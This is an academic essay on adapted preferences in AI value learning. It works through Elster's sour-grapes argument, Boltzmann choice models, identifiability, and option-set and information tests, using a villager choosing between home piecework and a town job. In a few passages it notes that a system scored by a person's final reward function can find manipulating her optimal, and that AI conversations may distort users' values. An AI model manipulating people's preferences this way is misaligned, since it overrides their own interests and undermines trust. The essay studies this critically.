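# Would They Still Want It? Option-Set and Information Tests for Adapted Preferences in Value Learning

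## Adapted preferences, choice models and the question the tests ask

An adapted preference is a preference that a person holds because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. (Philosophers usually write "adaptive preference".) The standard illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes and walks off saying they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to challenge utilitarianism in *Sour grapes* (1982), his chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). Utilitarians judge a state of affairs by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster therefore asked why preferences should guide a decision if a lack of options produced them.

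The fox can be entirely sincere in not wanting the grapes. Elster describes adaptation as a causal process that happens without the person noticing. Wanting things you can't have is hard to live with, so the wanting fades. The new preference also need not be bad for the person, or at least not bad without qualification. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adapted preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. The narrower problem is that anyone who treats the preference as evidence of what the grapes are like will misjudge them.

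### Learning values from choices

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words, and acts on the inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, a long-established method, the system observes someone's actions and infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this method assumes the person chooses nearly as well as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune chatbots, people compare two outputs, and the system fits a reward function to the comparisons.

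Both methods aim to find a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this outlook "preferentist" and trace it to rational choice theory in economics, where a person's choices are supposed to reveal their preferences. The outlook is widespread. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A learner built on this outlook has no obvious place to record where a preference came from.

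Adaptation matters most for people who have had the fewest options. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists it among the reasons not to align a system with revealed preferences, and quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier. A system that served such preferences would be acting on compromised data and would help keep the deprivation in place.

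It would also look successful while doing so, because a resigned person, like one who is content, picks the same thing every day, doesn't complain, and says it suits them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument about influence. If the only measure is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, it argues, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

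### How a choice model works

To say exactly what goes wrong, it helps to separate several things that the word "choice" runs together.

A person's *utility* for an outcome is a number that represents how much they want it. Only the differences between utilities matter for predicting choices, so adding 100 to every utility doesn't change the predictions. A person's *beliefs* are the outcomes they expect each option to lead to. People choose based on these beliefs, which can be wrong.

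The *feasible set* contains the options the person could in fact take. The *consideration set* contains the feasible options that the person noticed and weighed, and it is often smaller for good reasons. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) reviews consumer research in which looking at each additional brand takes effort, so a sensible shopper stops looking at some point, and stops sooner when deciding takes more effort. The *choice set* is the set the modeller assumes the person is choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when this assumed set differs from the person's actual one.

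A *choice model* is a formula that takes these ingredients and gives the probability of each choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as the logit or Luce rule:

P(c) = exp(b u(c)) / Σ exp(b u(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in the choice set.

Here u(c) is the utility of option c, or its expected utility where the outcome is uncertain, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and as b grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and notes that it underlies both the comparison model in learning from human feedback and a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning.

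If we divide the rule's probability for option c by its probability for option c′, the two sums cancel, which leaves exp(b(u(c) − u(c′))). The relative odds of two options therefore depend only on those two options. This property, which later sections will need, is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Pitis finds it compelling when the options are separate and says that it fails when they resemble each other.

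The rule also writes utility as u(c), with no reference to the option set, so a modeller who adds or removes options normally leaves the utilities unchanged. The fox is a counterexample, because removing an option changed how much he wanted it. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), many economists ignored such cases because they believed that preferences don't ultimately change, and that modelling the change would be mathematically counterproductive even if they did. Value learners have inherited both the formula and the habit of keeping utilities fixed when the options change.

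### A villager and two jobs

The example used from here on is adapted from a case in Elster's chapter, in which a farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but would still rather stay in the countryside. On the standard economic view, moving him to the city would make him worse off. Sen had objected that tastes about where and how to live usually come from past experience, and that initial reluctance to move doesn't imply a lasting dislike.

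In the version here, a villager does piecework at home, which pays 7. Call this option H. She says it is better than a job in town, T, which pays 13. Each unit of pay is worth 0.5 utility to her. Travelling to town costs her something too, and how much depends on which of two kinds of person she is:

- If she really favours home, the travel costs 5. Then u(H) = 3.5 and u(T) = 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, so home is ahead by 2.
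- If she really favours town, the travel costs 1. Then u(H) = 3.5 and u(T) = 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, so home is behind by 2.

Set b = 1. (The word "really" is a stipulation. It hands the reader the answer that a learner would have to find.)

Two other facts may help explain her contentment. The town job may have been closed to her, for example because the employer doesn't hire from her village. Or the job may be open to her, but she thinks it pays 8. In the second case she values the town job at 4 minus the cost of travel, so home looks better to her whichever kind of person she is. The table gives the utility difference as she sees it and the probability that she works at home.

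| Her situation | Favours home: u(H) − u(T) | Favours home: P(H) | Favours town: u(H) − u(T) | Favours town: P(H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town open, she knows it pays 13 | +2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Town open, she thinks it pays 8 | +4.5 | 0.99 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Town closed | no choice to make | 1 | no choice to make | 1 |

Suppose a value learner observes her choices. It is given the pay and the two possible travel costs, assigns equal prior probability to the two kinds of person, and models her as choosing between H and T with knowledge of the facts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the inference such a learner makes. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. After one day of piecework, the learner assigns a probability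 of 0.88 to the hypothesis that she favours home.

If the learner treats each day as a fresh choice, every further day at home multiplies the odds that she favours home by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. After ten days those odds are above 480 million to one.

If the town job was closed the whole time, she was certain to be at home on each of those days, whichever kind of person she was, so the correct odds after ten days are still one to one. The learner's near-certainty came entirely from the choice set it assumed. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when the person isn't shown an explicit menu, the learner has to guess at one, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference. The false belief about pay does less damage, but still a lot. If she thinks the town job pays 8, a day at home should multiply the odds by about 1.6.

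Her statement that home is better doesn't help the learner tell whether she favours home or her preference has adapted, because a villager would sincerely say it in either case.

### What the choices can settle

Economists and statisticians say that a quantity is *identified* when the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix its value. The villager gives a two-line illustration:

- Town open and pay known: she works at home with probability 0.88 or 0.12, so enough observed days identify which kind of person she is.
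- Town closed: she works at home with probability 1 either way, so no number of days identifies it.

Even the first line depends heavily on the "stated assumptions". The Boltzmann rule contains b and the utilities only as a product, so a villager with b = 1 and a utility difference of 2 behaves exactly like one with b = 2 and a difference of 1. She also behaves exactly like one with b = −1 and a difference of −2, who favours town and systematically picks what she likes less. That last hypothesis is silly, but none of her choices can count against it, and people rule it out because of the views they already have about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models doesn't rule out such anti-rational readings of human behaviour.

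Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give an everyday example. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more than oranges, or their utility function may assign a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. In the second case, the purchases are just as optimal, but the learner has learned nothing about the person's taste in fruit. The learner therefore has to start with some restriction on the form of utility functions, which it can't get from the purchases themselves.

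Data and assumptions often narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. The quantity is then *partly identified*. Suppose the town job is open, the villager knows the pay, and she works at home on 88 per cent of days over a very long record. The product of b and the utility difference must then be about 2. If the learner no longer has her travel cost and assumes only that b lies between 0.5 and 2, the difference must lie between 1 and 4, which shows that she favours home but only roughly by how much.

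### The two tests

The tests that are the subject of the remaining sections each ask about a choice the person hasn't made.

The *option-set test* asks: would the person still prefer this if more options were open?

The *information test* asks: would the person still prefer this if someone corrected their false or missing beliefs?

The fable can illustrate either a mistaken belief or a changed preference. In La Fontaine's French version, the fox declares the grapes too green, which Elster notes is a mistake about the grapes. This fox may want ripe grapes as much as ever, in which case the remedy is to tell him that these are ripe. That news would not move a fox who has stopped caring for grapes, and we would have to put the grapes within his reach to learn anything from him. Elster counts only the second case as adaptation proper and calls the first wishful thinking, though he grants that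 the two can be hard to tell apart. A value learner can misread contentment in either case. For the villager, the option-set test concerns what she would choose if the town employer would hire her, and the information test concerns what she would choose if she knew that the job paid 13. She may need both tests, since a person shut out of a job has little reason to find out what it pays.

The idea behind the information test already appears in writing on alignment. Gabriel considers a system that does what a person would want if rational and informed, and notes a drawback, which is that the system must correct the preferences it observes and so no longer works strictly from observation. The option-set test also requires such a correction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues more generally that every system that learns preferences from behaviour needs built-in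 assumptions about how the two are related. In its experiments, people judging what someone valued allowed for ignorance and lapses of will, rather than simply inferring that the person most valued what they chose most often.

The villager's record contains a run of days at home and one sincere remark. To find out what she would do if the town job were open to her and she knew the pay, a learner can calculate the answer from a choice model, ask her, or arrange for her to try the job. It also needs a criterion, set beforehand, for which answers would count as a sign of adaptation, and Elster proposed a formal one.

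## Deciding which counterfactual to test and what result counts

Anyone applying Elster's criterion must first specify which choice they are asking about. "Would you still want this if more options were open?" can mean several things, and the villager can answer each differently.

### Three questions in one

Someone who puts the option-set test to the villager may be asking any of these:

- *Opened today*: what would she choose if the town employer started hiring from her village this morning?
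- *Always open*: what would she want now if the employer had hired from her village all along?
- *Lived with*: what would she want if the job opened and she then worked there for a year?

So far her travel cost has been fixed, but suppose it depends on her history. After years at home she dreads the road, and her travel cost is 5. If the job had always been open, she would have started young, with friends, and her travel cost would be 1. If she started now, a year of practice would lower it to 3, since she would know the road but still walk it alone. She knows the pay in every case, and b is still 1.

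| Question | Cost of travel | u(H) − u(T) | P(H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened today | 5 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Always open | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lived with | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

The three answers are that she would probably stay at home, that she would probably have gone to town, and that she would be indifferent. None of these is a mistake, so a tester who doesn't say beforehand which question counts can pick the convenient answer afterwards.

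Answering these questions also takes different evidence. The employer could answer the opened-today question in a morning by offering her the job, and the lived-with question in a year. No trial on her can answer the always-open question, because it concerns a past she didn't have. The nearest substitute is to use data from villages where the employer did hire and assume that the people there are otherwise like her. This is awkward, since the always-open question is the one about whether she prefers home *because* town was out of reach.

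One reason to choose the lived-with question is that she would know the most by then. Sen's remark about initial reluctance to move also supports that choice. Elster, in his chapter in Sen and Williams, reads the remark as favouring the labourer's move if he would come to prefer the city. But we need to know whether he would prefer it because he had learned what city life is like or because he had resigned himself to it, as he earlier had to the countryside. Elster argues that if people simply come to prefer wherever they live, Sen's argument implies that we can ignore preferences altogether.

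An experiment with chatbots shows the same ambiguity in real data. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to 28 days of daily conversations with an AI and asked them, before and after, whom they would prefer for discussing personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those assigned open-ended conversations. It hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics (20.2 to 19.0), so the conversations caused at least part of the increase. But these percentages would look the same whether people had found out that the AI was good to talk to or had merely got used to it.

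Designers of value learners face a version of this choice when they decide whose judgement, among a person's earlier and later selves, a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares several candidates:

- The *initial reward* objective scores the whole future by the reward function the person starts with. Anything she learns later counts for nothing.
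- The *final reward* objective scores it by the function she ends up with. A system can then do well by changing her, and the paper has an example where manipulation is optimal even when the system plans only one step ahead.
- The *natural shifts* objective uses the functions she would have had if the system had done nothing. This gives up on the system helping her to improve on them.

The initial objective corresponds roughly to the opened-today question and the final objective to the lived-with question, but nothing on this list corresponds to the always-open question. If the system does nothing, the town job stays closed, so the villager's "natural" preferences are the ones that need testing.

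### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster offers several criteria for telling adapted preferences from others. The simplest is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free either to do it or not to do it, and knows this, then necessity can't have shaped the want. He adds that many other disreputable mechanisms still might have.

Suppose the town job opens, the villager hears about it, and she stays at home. Her want to stay passes the test because the criterion depends only on whether she is free now. But on the numbers above, she stays because the road carries a penalty of 5 for her, and it carries that penalty because the job was closed for years. Necessity shaped her want, and the want remained after the necessity ended.

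Elster uses a more demanding counterfactual elsewhere in the same chapter. Some couples who love each other marry partly to create a barrier against leaving on a whim. He writes that the barrier may later explain their love, in the sense that their preferences would have changed without it. That is an always-open counterfactual, and it is the right one for the villager too. A tester could get closer to it by waiting until she has been free for some time, so that habits formed under constraint have a chance to fade. But how long to wait depends on how quickly such habits fade, which the tester would have to assume or measure in other people.

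The condition that she *knows* she is free also matters, because people who have had few options may doubt a new one. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, remarks that the poor may not accept an offer straight away, because things have always been bad and they reasonably expect the scheme to fail. If the villager ignores the first announcement, it may be because she doesn't believe it.

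### Wants beyond reach

If nobody can open the job, Elster suggests looking at the person's other wants. Someone who wants many things they can't have evidently doesn't habitually adjust their wants to what is available, which is some reason to trust the wants they can satisfy. A small feasible set should make us more suspicious. Even with a large one, we may suspect adaptation if the person thinks the best option they can have is also the best there is.

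Elster calls this a weaker reason than the freedom to do otherwise, and I think it is much weaker. It concerns a person's wants in general, while the learner needs evidence about one of them. The villager may complain about the lack of a clinic and a decent road and still have come to accept that the job is closed to her. Conversely, a person who wants nothing out of reach may just be lucky that the things she wants are available.

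Unsatisfied wants are also hard to interpret. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army, that soldiers in services with better promotion prospects were more frustrated about promotion. He suggests that good prospects may have released these soldiers from adaptation, so that they began to want what they had previously written off. The sociologist Robert Merton instead argued that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes, in which case their expectations may have changed but not their wants. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

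### Strict reversals

Elster's formal criterion compares how a person ranks things under two different feasible sets, S₁ and S₂. Write x P₁ y for "the person strictly prefers x to y when the feasible set is S₁", and P₂ for the same under S₂. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, explain strict preference as wanting one thing more than another, and indifference as wanting both equally. Elster's condition for autonomous preferences, which he puts forward tentatively, is then:

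There are no options x and y, feasible or not, such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

The condition forbids preference reversals, but it allows a preference to become indifference and indifference to become a preference. The fox's case helps explain why. To stop longing for the grapes, he only has to stop preferring them to the fruit he can reach, and indifference is enough for that. If he ranks them below the raspberries, he has adjusted more than his situation requires, and Elster thinks adaptation tends to overshoot in this way. Losing the grapes also gives the fox no reason to change his preference between raspberries and strawberries.

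Elster gives an example that he calls conjectural. A free man would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a camp guard. After he is sent to a camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last.

| Pair | Preferred when free | Preferred in the camp | Strict reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
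| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | No |
| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | Yes |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | Yes |

Elster treats the reversals as a bad sign, but not the mere fact that in both situations the man's favourite is something he can have. If the camp had made him indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and he had still ranked both above being a guard, no pair would have reversed, and Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

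A value learner would see no reversal in the guard's choices, though. He lives as a civilian while free and later becomes a guard inside a camp, and a fixed ranking of civilian, then guard, then prisoner explains both choices. The reversals are in how he ranks options he isn't taking, and the learner would have to get those rankings from what he says. If he chooses noisily, the learner can infer more about them from his choices, because under the Boltzmann choice rule a person's occasional departures from their favourite go more often to the second-best option than to the third. But nobody chooses between civilian life and guarding a camp often enough for this to help. The learner can infer even less from the villager's choices, since she has only one option while the town job is closed.

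Even when the tester has both rankings, adaptation is only one of several possible causes of a reversal. The condition has no term for beliefs. For example, the villager who really favours town puts home slightly ahead because she thinks the job pays 8. If the employer opens the job and posts the true pay on the same day, her ranking reverses even though what she wants hasn't changed. To use the condition as an option-set test, the tester has to hold her beliefs fixed, or at least correct them before the job opens.

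Some people want things because they can't have them. Elster calls these preferences counteradaptive, or "forbidden fruit", and gives the example of someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. The condition rules this out too, because it is a strict reversal, but the ranking favours the unavailable option, whereas an adapted preference favours the available one. The tester therefore has to record which option was closed when the person ranked it higher or lower, not just that the ranking reversed. If the villager ranked town below home while it was closed and above home once it opened, the pattern fits adaptation. If she ranked town above home while it was closed and below home once it opened, it fits forbidden fruit. Adaptation makes a value learner undervalue the closed option, while forbidden fruit makes it overvalue that option.

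The condition also misses some cases. Suppose the closure had made the villager indifferent between home and town, when with the job open she would put town ahead by 2. No pair reverses strictly, so Elster would not object, but a learner that took her indifference at face value would wrongly conclude that opening the job would not benefit her. She may also never have thought about working in town, and so have no ranking to reverse. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that real people probably don't have a preference between every pair of alternatives, and that gaining a preference where there was none is also a kind of preference change.

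### Putting the old situation back

Another criterion, whether a preference reverses when the person's circumstances do, is meant to separate adaptation from learning. If a labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it because he has learned about city life, moving him back won't by itself undo the preference, but it will if he only got used to the city. So we could open the town job to the villager, let her work there, close it again and ask her what she thinks of home.

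Elster claims only that irreversibility distinguishes learned preferences from adapted ones in cases like the labourer's. Elsewhere a preference may survive the return without having been learned, as addictions sometimes do, and a learned preference may disappear because learning can be undone. The villager's case is like the labourer's, so the criterion provides some evidence there. But her year on the road will also leave her with habits and friendships in town that take time to fade, and a tester who asks her the day after the job closes may mistake their influence for knowledge.

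What she says while she still has the job is ambiguous as well. According to Elster, a person whose feasible set changes may be *released* from adaptation or may *readapt* to the new set. The clearest sign of release is that what they now want most is again out of reach. If the villager takes the job and soon wants to run the workshop, that looks like release. If she takes it and says that piece-rate work in town is the best possible life and that she can't see what she ever liked about the village, a tester should suspect that she has readapted. Elster's labourer shows a subtler sign of readaptation. After moving to the city, he reverses his ranking of ways of *farming* and puts first the mechanised kinds he used to put last.

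### Same choices, different histories

All these criteria rely on what a person does or says under different circumstances. Whether that is enough depends on what preferences are. Strohmaier and Messerli report that many economists treat talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice. On that view, once we know every choice a person would make, there is nothing more to find out. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves hold that preferences are mental states that cause choices. Choices are then evidence about those states, and two people could make all the same choices for different reasons.

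This matters most for character planning, which means deliberately shaping one's own wants to fit what is possible, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Elster does not object to it on grounds of autonomy, but he says that a planner usually learns to value what she has, while someone whose preferences adapt usually devalues what she can't have. In his example of a less than perfect marriage, a man may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

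The difference between planning and adaptation can be hard to see in choices. Suppose two women each value life at home at 3.5 and life in town at 5.5, and then the job in town becomes unavailable. One deliberately puts care into her home life until she values it at 7.5. The other, without noticing, comes to value town at only 1.5. Both now value home more than town by 2, and if the job opened today, each would stay at home with probability 0.88. Repeating that offer would not tell them apart, but offering something else might. If a neighbouring farm has work worth 5.5 to both women, the planner will probably stay at home and the other will probably go. This test assumes that neither woman's view of the farm has shifted, and it relies on planners upgrading what they have and adapters downgrading what they can't have, which are only tendencies. Elster concludes that, in general, we can tell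 planning from adaptation only by looking at how the want formed.

What to look for in that process has proved hard to state. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds that each of Elster's suggestions draws the line between adaptation and planning in the wrong place. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger undermines autonomy. He also says that drives produce adaptation, while planning comes from preferences about one's own preferences. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but whose upbringing has left her wanting to have only obedient desires. If the wish to be obedient wins, a preference about preferences has shaped what she wants, but the result still looks like something her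 circumstances did to her.

Colburn's own proposal is *covert influence*. An influence on a preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it stays hidden from the person. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience may come out wanting ice cream and thinking they want it because it's nice. Once they know about the frames, either the want becomes an unwelcome craving or they find another reason for it, and in both cases the old explanation no longer holds. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. A planner's preference doesn't depend on covert influence, because she can know exactly why she has it and still keep it.

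This suggests a test that doesn't require making the job available. The tester tells the villager that she may prefer home because the employer doesn't hire from her village, then checks whether she still prefers it. If she doesn't, her preference probably depended on something covert. A preference that survives is harder to interpret, because by Colburn's account a person who hears the explanation may come up with new reasons. Her preference would then no longer be covert, but it may have been before the test. The test also requires the explanation to be correct, and the tester may have only guessed at it.

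Others have looked for the fault in the person's reasons. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* locates it in a shift in what those reasons mean. For example, the villager might always have wanted "a good job" but have stopped meaning one that pays. This fault too lies in her reasoning, and the shift need not change any of her choices.

### The person's own verdict

The philosopher Donald Bruckner doesn't think we need the history. Under his test, which Breakey (2010) quotes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. For Bruckner, it doesn't matter whether she acquired the preference autonomously, so long as she could autonomously keep it. The villager passes if, after thinking about why she likes working at home, she is glad that she does.

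Breakey supports this with the example of Amy, a tennis player whose parents, hoping for a fortune, forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and loves the game, and taking it away from her would be a loss. Breakey also argues that most people would endorse having given up a hopeless desire, because they want to be happy and hopeless desires make them miserable. The exceptions are adaptations that rest on a mistake about where happiness can be found.

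The test replaces a counterfactual about options with one about reflection, which is much easier to test because one can ask her to reflect. But endorsements can adapt too. Friedman's obedient wife would reflect on her obedience and approve of it. Bruckner is also asking a somewhat different question, whether a preference gives its holder a good reason to act. It may well do so even if a value learner can't infer from it what she would choose if the job were open.

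A test close to Bruckner's is already used on conversations with AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes rules for deciding whether an AI distorted a user's values or the user legitimately developed them. The signs of distortion are later statements by the user, for example that the AI talked them into a moral position or that the position was never authentically theirs. The user must also connect their regret to the AI, and where that connection is unclear the rules call for "Unknown" or "No". This is sensible if the aim is to avoid false accusations, but it excludes users whose values shifted so completely that they never regretted the change, who are the resigned people the option-set test is supposed to find.

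Another way to avoid relying on history or counterfactuals is to judge a preference by its content. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) sets out Martha Nussbaum's view that a changed preference is a problem only if it is for something a person shouldn't prefer. An adult who has given up on becoming the world's best opera singer has adapted, often for the better. On this view, a film that persuades women to seek paid work improves their preferences, but an equally informative film that persuaded them to stay indoors would not. A value learner could apply this test only if someone had already given it a list of what is worth wanting, which would include much of what it was trying to learn.

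### Whether anything changed at all

Baber thinks the adapted preferences that most of these tests target are rare. On her account, a preference is a disposition to choose. A person prefers x to y if she would choose x after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, whether or not she yearns for it. The fox stops yearning for the grapes when he can't get them, but he was disposed to jump for them all along, so his preference never changed. Baber compares him to a dieter who no longer craves cheese and walks past the cheese counter, but would eat it tomorrow if it stopped being fattening.

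Baber then rereads Nussbaum's cases. Jayamma hauls bricks at a kiln for very low pay and doesn't complain. Baber thinks Jayamma sees no chance of anything better and sensibly doesn't waste energy on it, but would take a better job if one came up. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she thought the alternative was the street. She left when she learned that her family would take her back. Baber's example of a real change in preferences is the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. They grew attached to their captors, and one of them begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. They passed up a chance at what they would formerly have wanted.

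Vasanti's case is convincing as far as it goes, because she did leave. The information test also applies to her case, since a false belief was keeping her there. Breakey reads the case as resignation, in which a person still hates her situation but has stopped treating her own wishes as a reason to act. On that reading too, Vasanti never preferred her situation. Jayamma would very plausibly take a better job, but Baber infers this and reports no offer. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh are harder to interpret. They had no reliable clean water and didn't protest until a government programme raised the subject, and then they demanded it. Nussbaum thinks the programme changed entrenched preferences. Baber thinks the women had wanted clean water throughout and learned that they could get it. To decide between these interpretations, someone would have had to ask the women the opened-today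 question *before* the programme, and neither account includes an answer.

Some of the disagreement is about words. When the villager takes the job on the first morning, Elster sees a strict reversal and concludes that her old ranking was adapted, while Baber sees a woman who preferred town all along. A value learner doesn't need to settle which of them is right, since both say it was wrong to read her days at home as a preference for home. The two views differ in practice when she turns the job down. Under the freedom criterion, her refusal counts in her favour. For Baber, it means she really prefers home, and if she once preferred town, her preference has changed for good, as the hostages' did. Elster's tests therefore mostly pick up adaptations that go away when circumstances change, while Baber counts only the ones that stay, so it isn't surprising that she finds fewer.

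Baber's definition also relies on the opened-today question. The villager whose road costs her 5 after years of exclusion would stay at home if fully informed, so by this definition she prefers home, even though she would have preferred town under a fairer employer. *Constructive Alignment* warns more generally that aligning a system to a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

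Which account to use therefore depends on what the learner is going to do. It needs only the opened-today answer to predict whether she will take an offer, but it needs to know something about the cause to decide how to treat a change in what she wants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view from data on people's judgements about who should get a donated kidney, which shifted over time. It argues that the right technical remedy depends on why the judgements shifted. Recent answers deserve more weight if people have legitimately changed their minds, while methods that tolerate noise are better if people are answering inconsistently.

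The table applies the four accounts to the villager. At first the job is closed to her, and she says home is better. She knows the pay throughout.

| What the tester finds | Elster | Colburn | Bruckner | Baber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The job opens and she takes it | Strict reversal, so the earlier ranking was adapted | Undecided until we know what explained the earlier ranking | Undecided until we know if she would have endorsed the earlier ranking | She preferred town all along |
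| The job opens, she believes it, and she stays at home | Necessity isn't shaping her want (though old habit may be) | Undecided, since a covert influence may have lasted | Rational if she would endorse it on reflection | She prefers home, and this is a change only if she once preferred town |
| She takes the job, it closes, and she again says home is better | Probably adaptation and not learning | Undecided until we know what explains the return | Rational if she would endorse it on reflection | She probably still prefers town and has stopped yearning for it |
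| The job stays closed, she hears that this may explain her preference, and she stands by it | Undecided | Not covert now, but it may have been before | Rational if she has really reflected | Undecided until we know what she would choose |

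## Finding out which options the person had and noticed

The option-set test checks what a person would choose from a larger set of options than the one she had, so applying it requires knowing which options she had. A value learner also needs this information to interpret the choices it has already seen, because a choice from a set with one member "reveals nothing" about preferences (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021, *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*).

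### One unknown fact

The table again uses the villager who knows the pay and the learner that starts with even odds on her taste. The first two rows repeat the earlier results, and the third shows the result when the learner is uncertain whether the job was open.

| What the learner assumes about the town job | Probability that she favours home, after one day | After ten days |
| --- | --- | --- |
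| Open throughout | 0.88 | Almost 1 |
| Closed throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even odds that it was open throughout or closed throughout | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The last row averages her chance of being at home over two cases, one where the job is open (0.88 if she favours home, 0.12 if she favours town) and one where it is closed (1 either way). The averages are 0.94 and 0.56, so the probability that she favours home is 0.94/(0.94 + 0.56), or 0.63. Over ten days with the job open, she stays home every day with probability 0.88¹⁰, or 0.28, if she favours home, and almost never if she favours town. The averages are then 0.64 and 0.50, which give a probability of 0.56.

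So this learner's confidence about the villager's taste is lower after ten days than after one, as it should be. Even a villager who favours home would go to town about one day in eight if she could, so ten straight days at home suggest that she couldn't. The learner's probability that the job was open drops from 0.50 to 0.33 after the first day and to 0.12 after the tenth. If she had gone to town on just one of the ten days, that would prove the job was open, and the other nine days would put the odds that she favours home at almost nine million to one.

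This result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the job was either open or closed for the whole period. If the learner instead assumes that a fresh coin toss decides each morning whether the job is open, every day at home multiplies the odds that she favours home by about 1.7, and ten days take them to about 180 to one. The data and the average chance of an open job are the same in both versions. An employer's rule against hiring from her village fits the whole-period version, and an unreliable bus fits the daily one.

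The other assumption is that whether the job was open has nothing to do with her taste, which is false if preferences adapt. Suppose the learner's prior is that 80 per cent of villagers come to favour home if the job has always been closed to them, compared with half of other villagers. After ten days, the learner assigns a probability of 0.82 to "favours home". This may be a good answer to the opened-today question, but nearly all of it comes from the prior about adaptation rather than from her behaviour.

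### Getting the choice set wrong

In reward learning, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan introduced the problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

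They sort such errors by how the learner's assumed set of options differs from the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was open to the person.

| Class | The learner's assumed set | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
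| B2 | Adds options she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

(There is no B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't include one that she lacked.)

The regret figures come from simulations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in one corner and gets a reward for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. Lava on some squares and the passing of time also affect the reward, by amounts the robot doesn't know. A simulated person shows it the best route from her own set of routes. The robot then infers the reward twice, once assuming her real set and once assuming a wrong one, and plans a route from each inference. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set. Regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes brings the robot's inference closer to the truth by luck.

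The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors about the set didn't change what the robot did. The large mean in B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst of the 24 cases in that class, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of the mean. In these high-regret cases, the person took the worst of the routes the robot assumed she had. The robot saw her take a long route through lava, assumed she had turned down short routes with less lava, and inferred that she liked both lava and delay.

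Another grid shows how easy it is to get the option set wrong. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because to a human the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. That one extra route was enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

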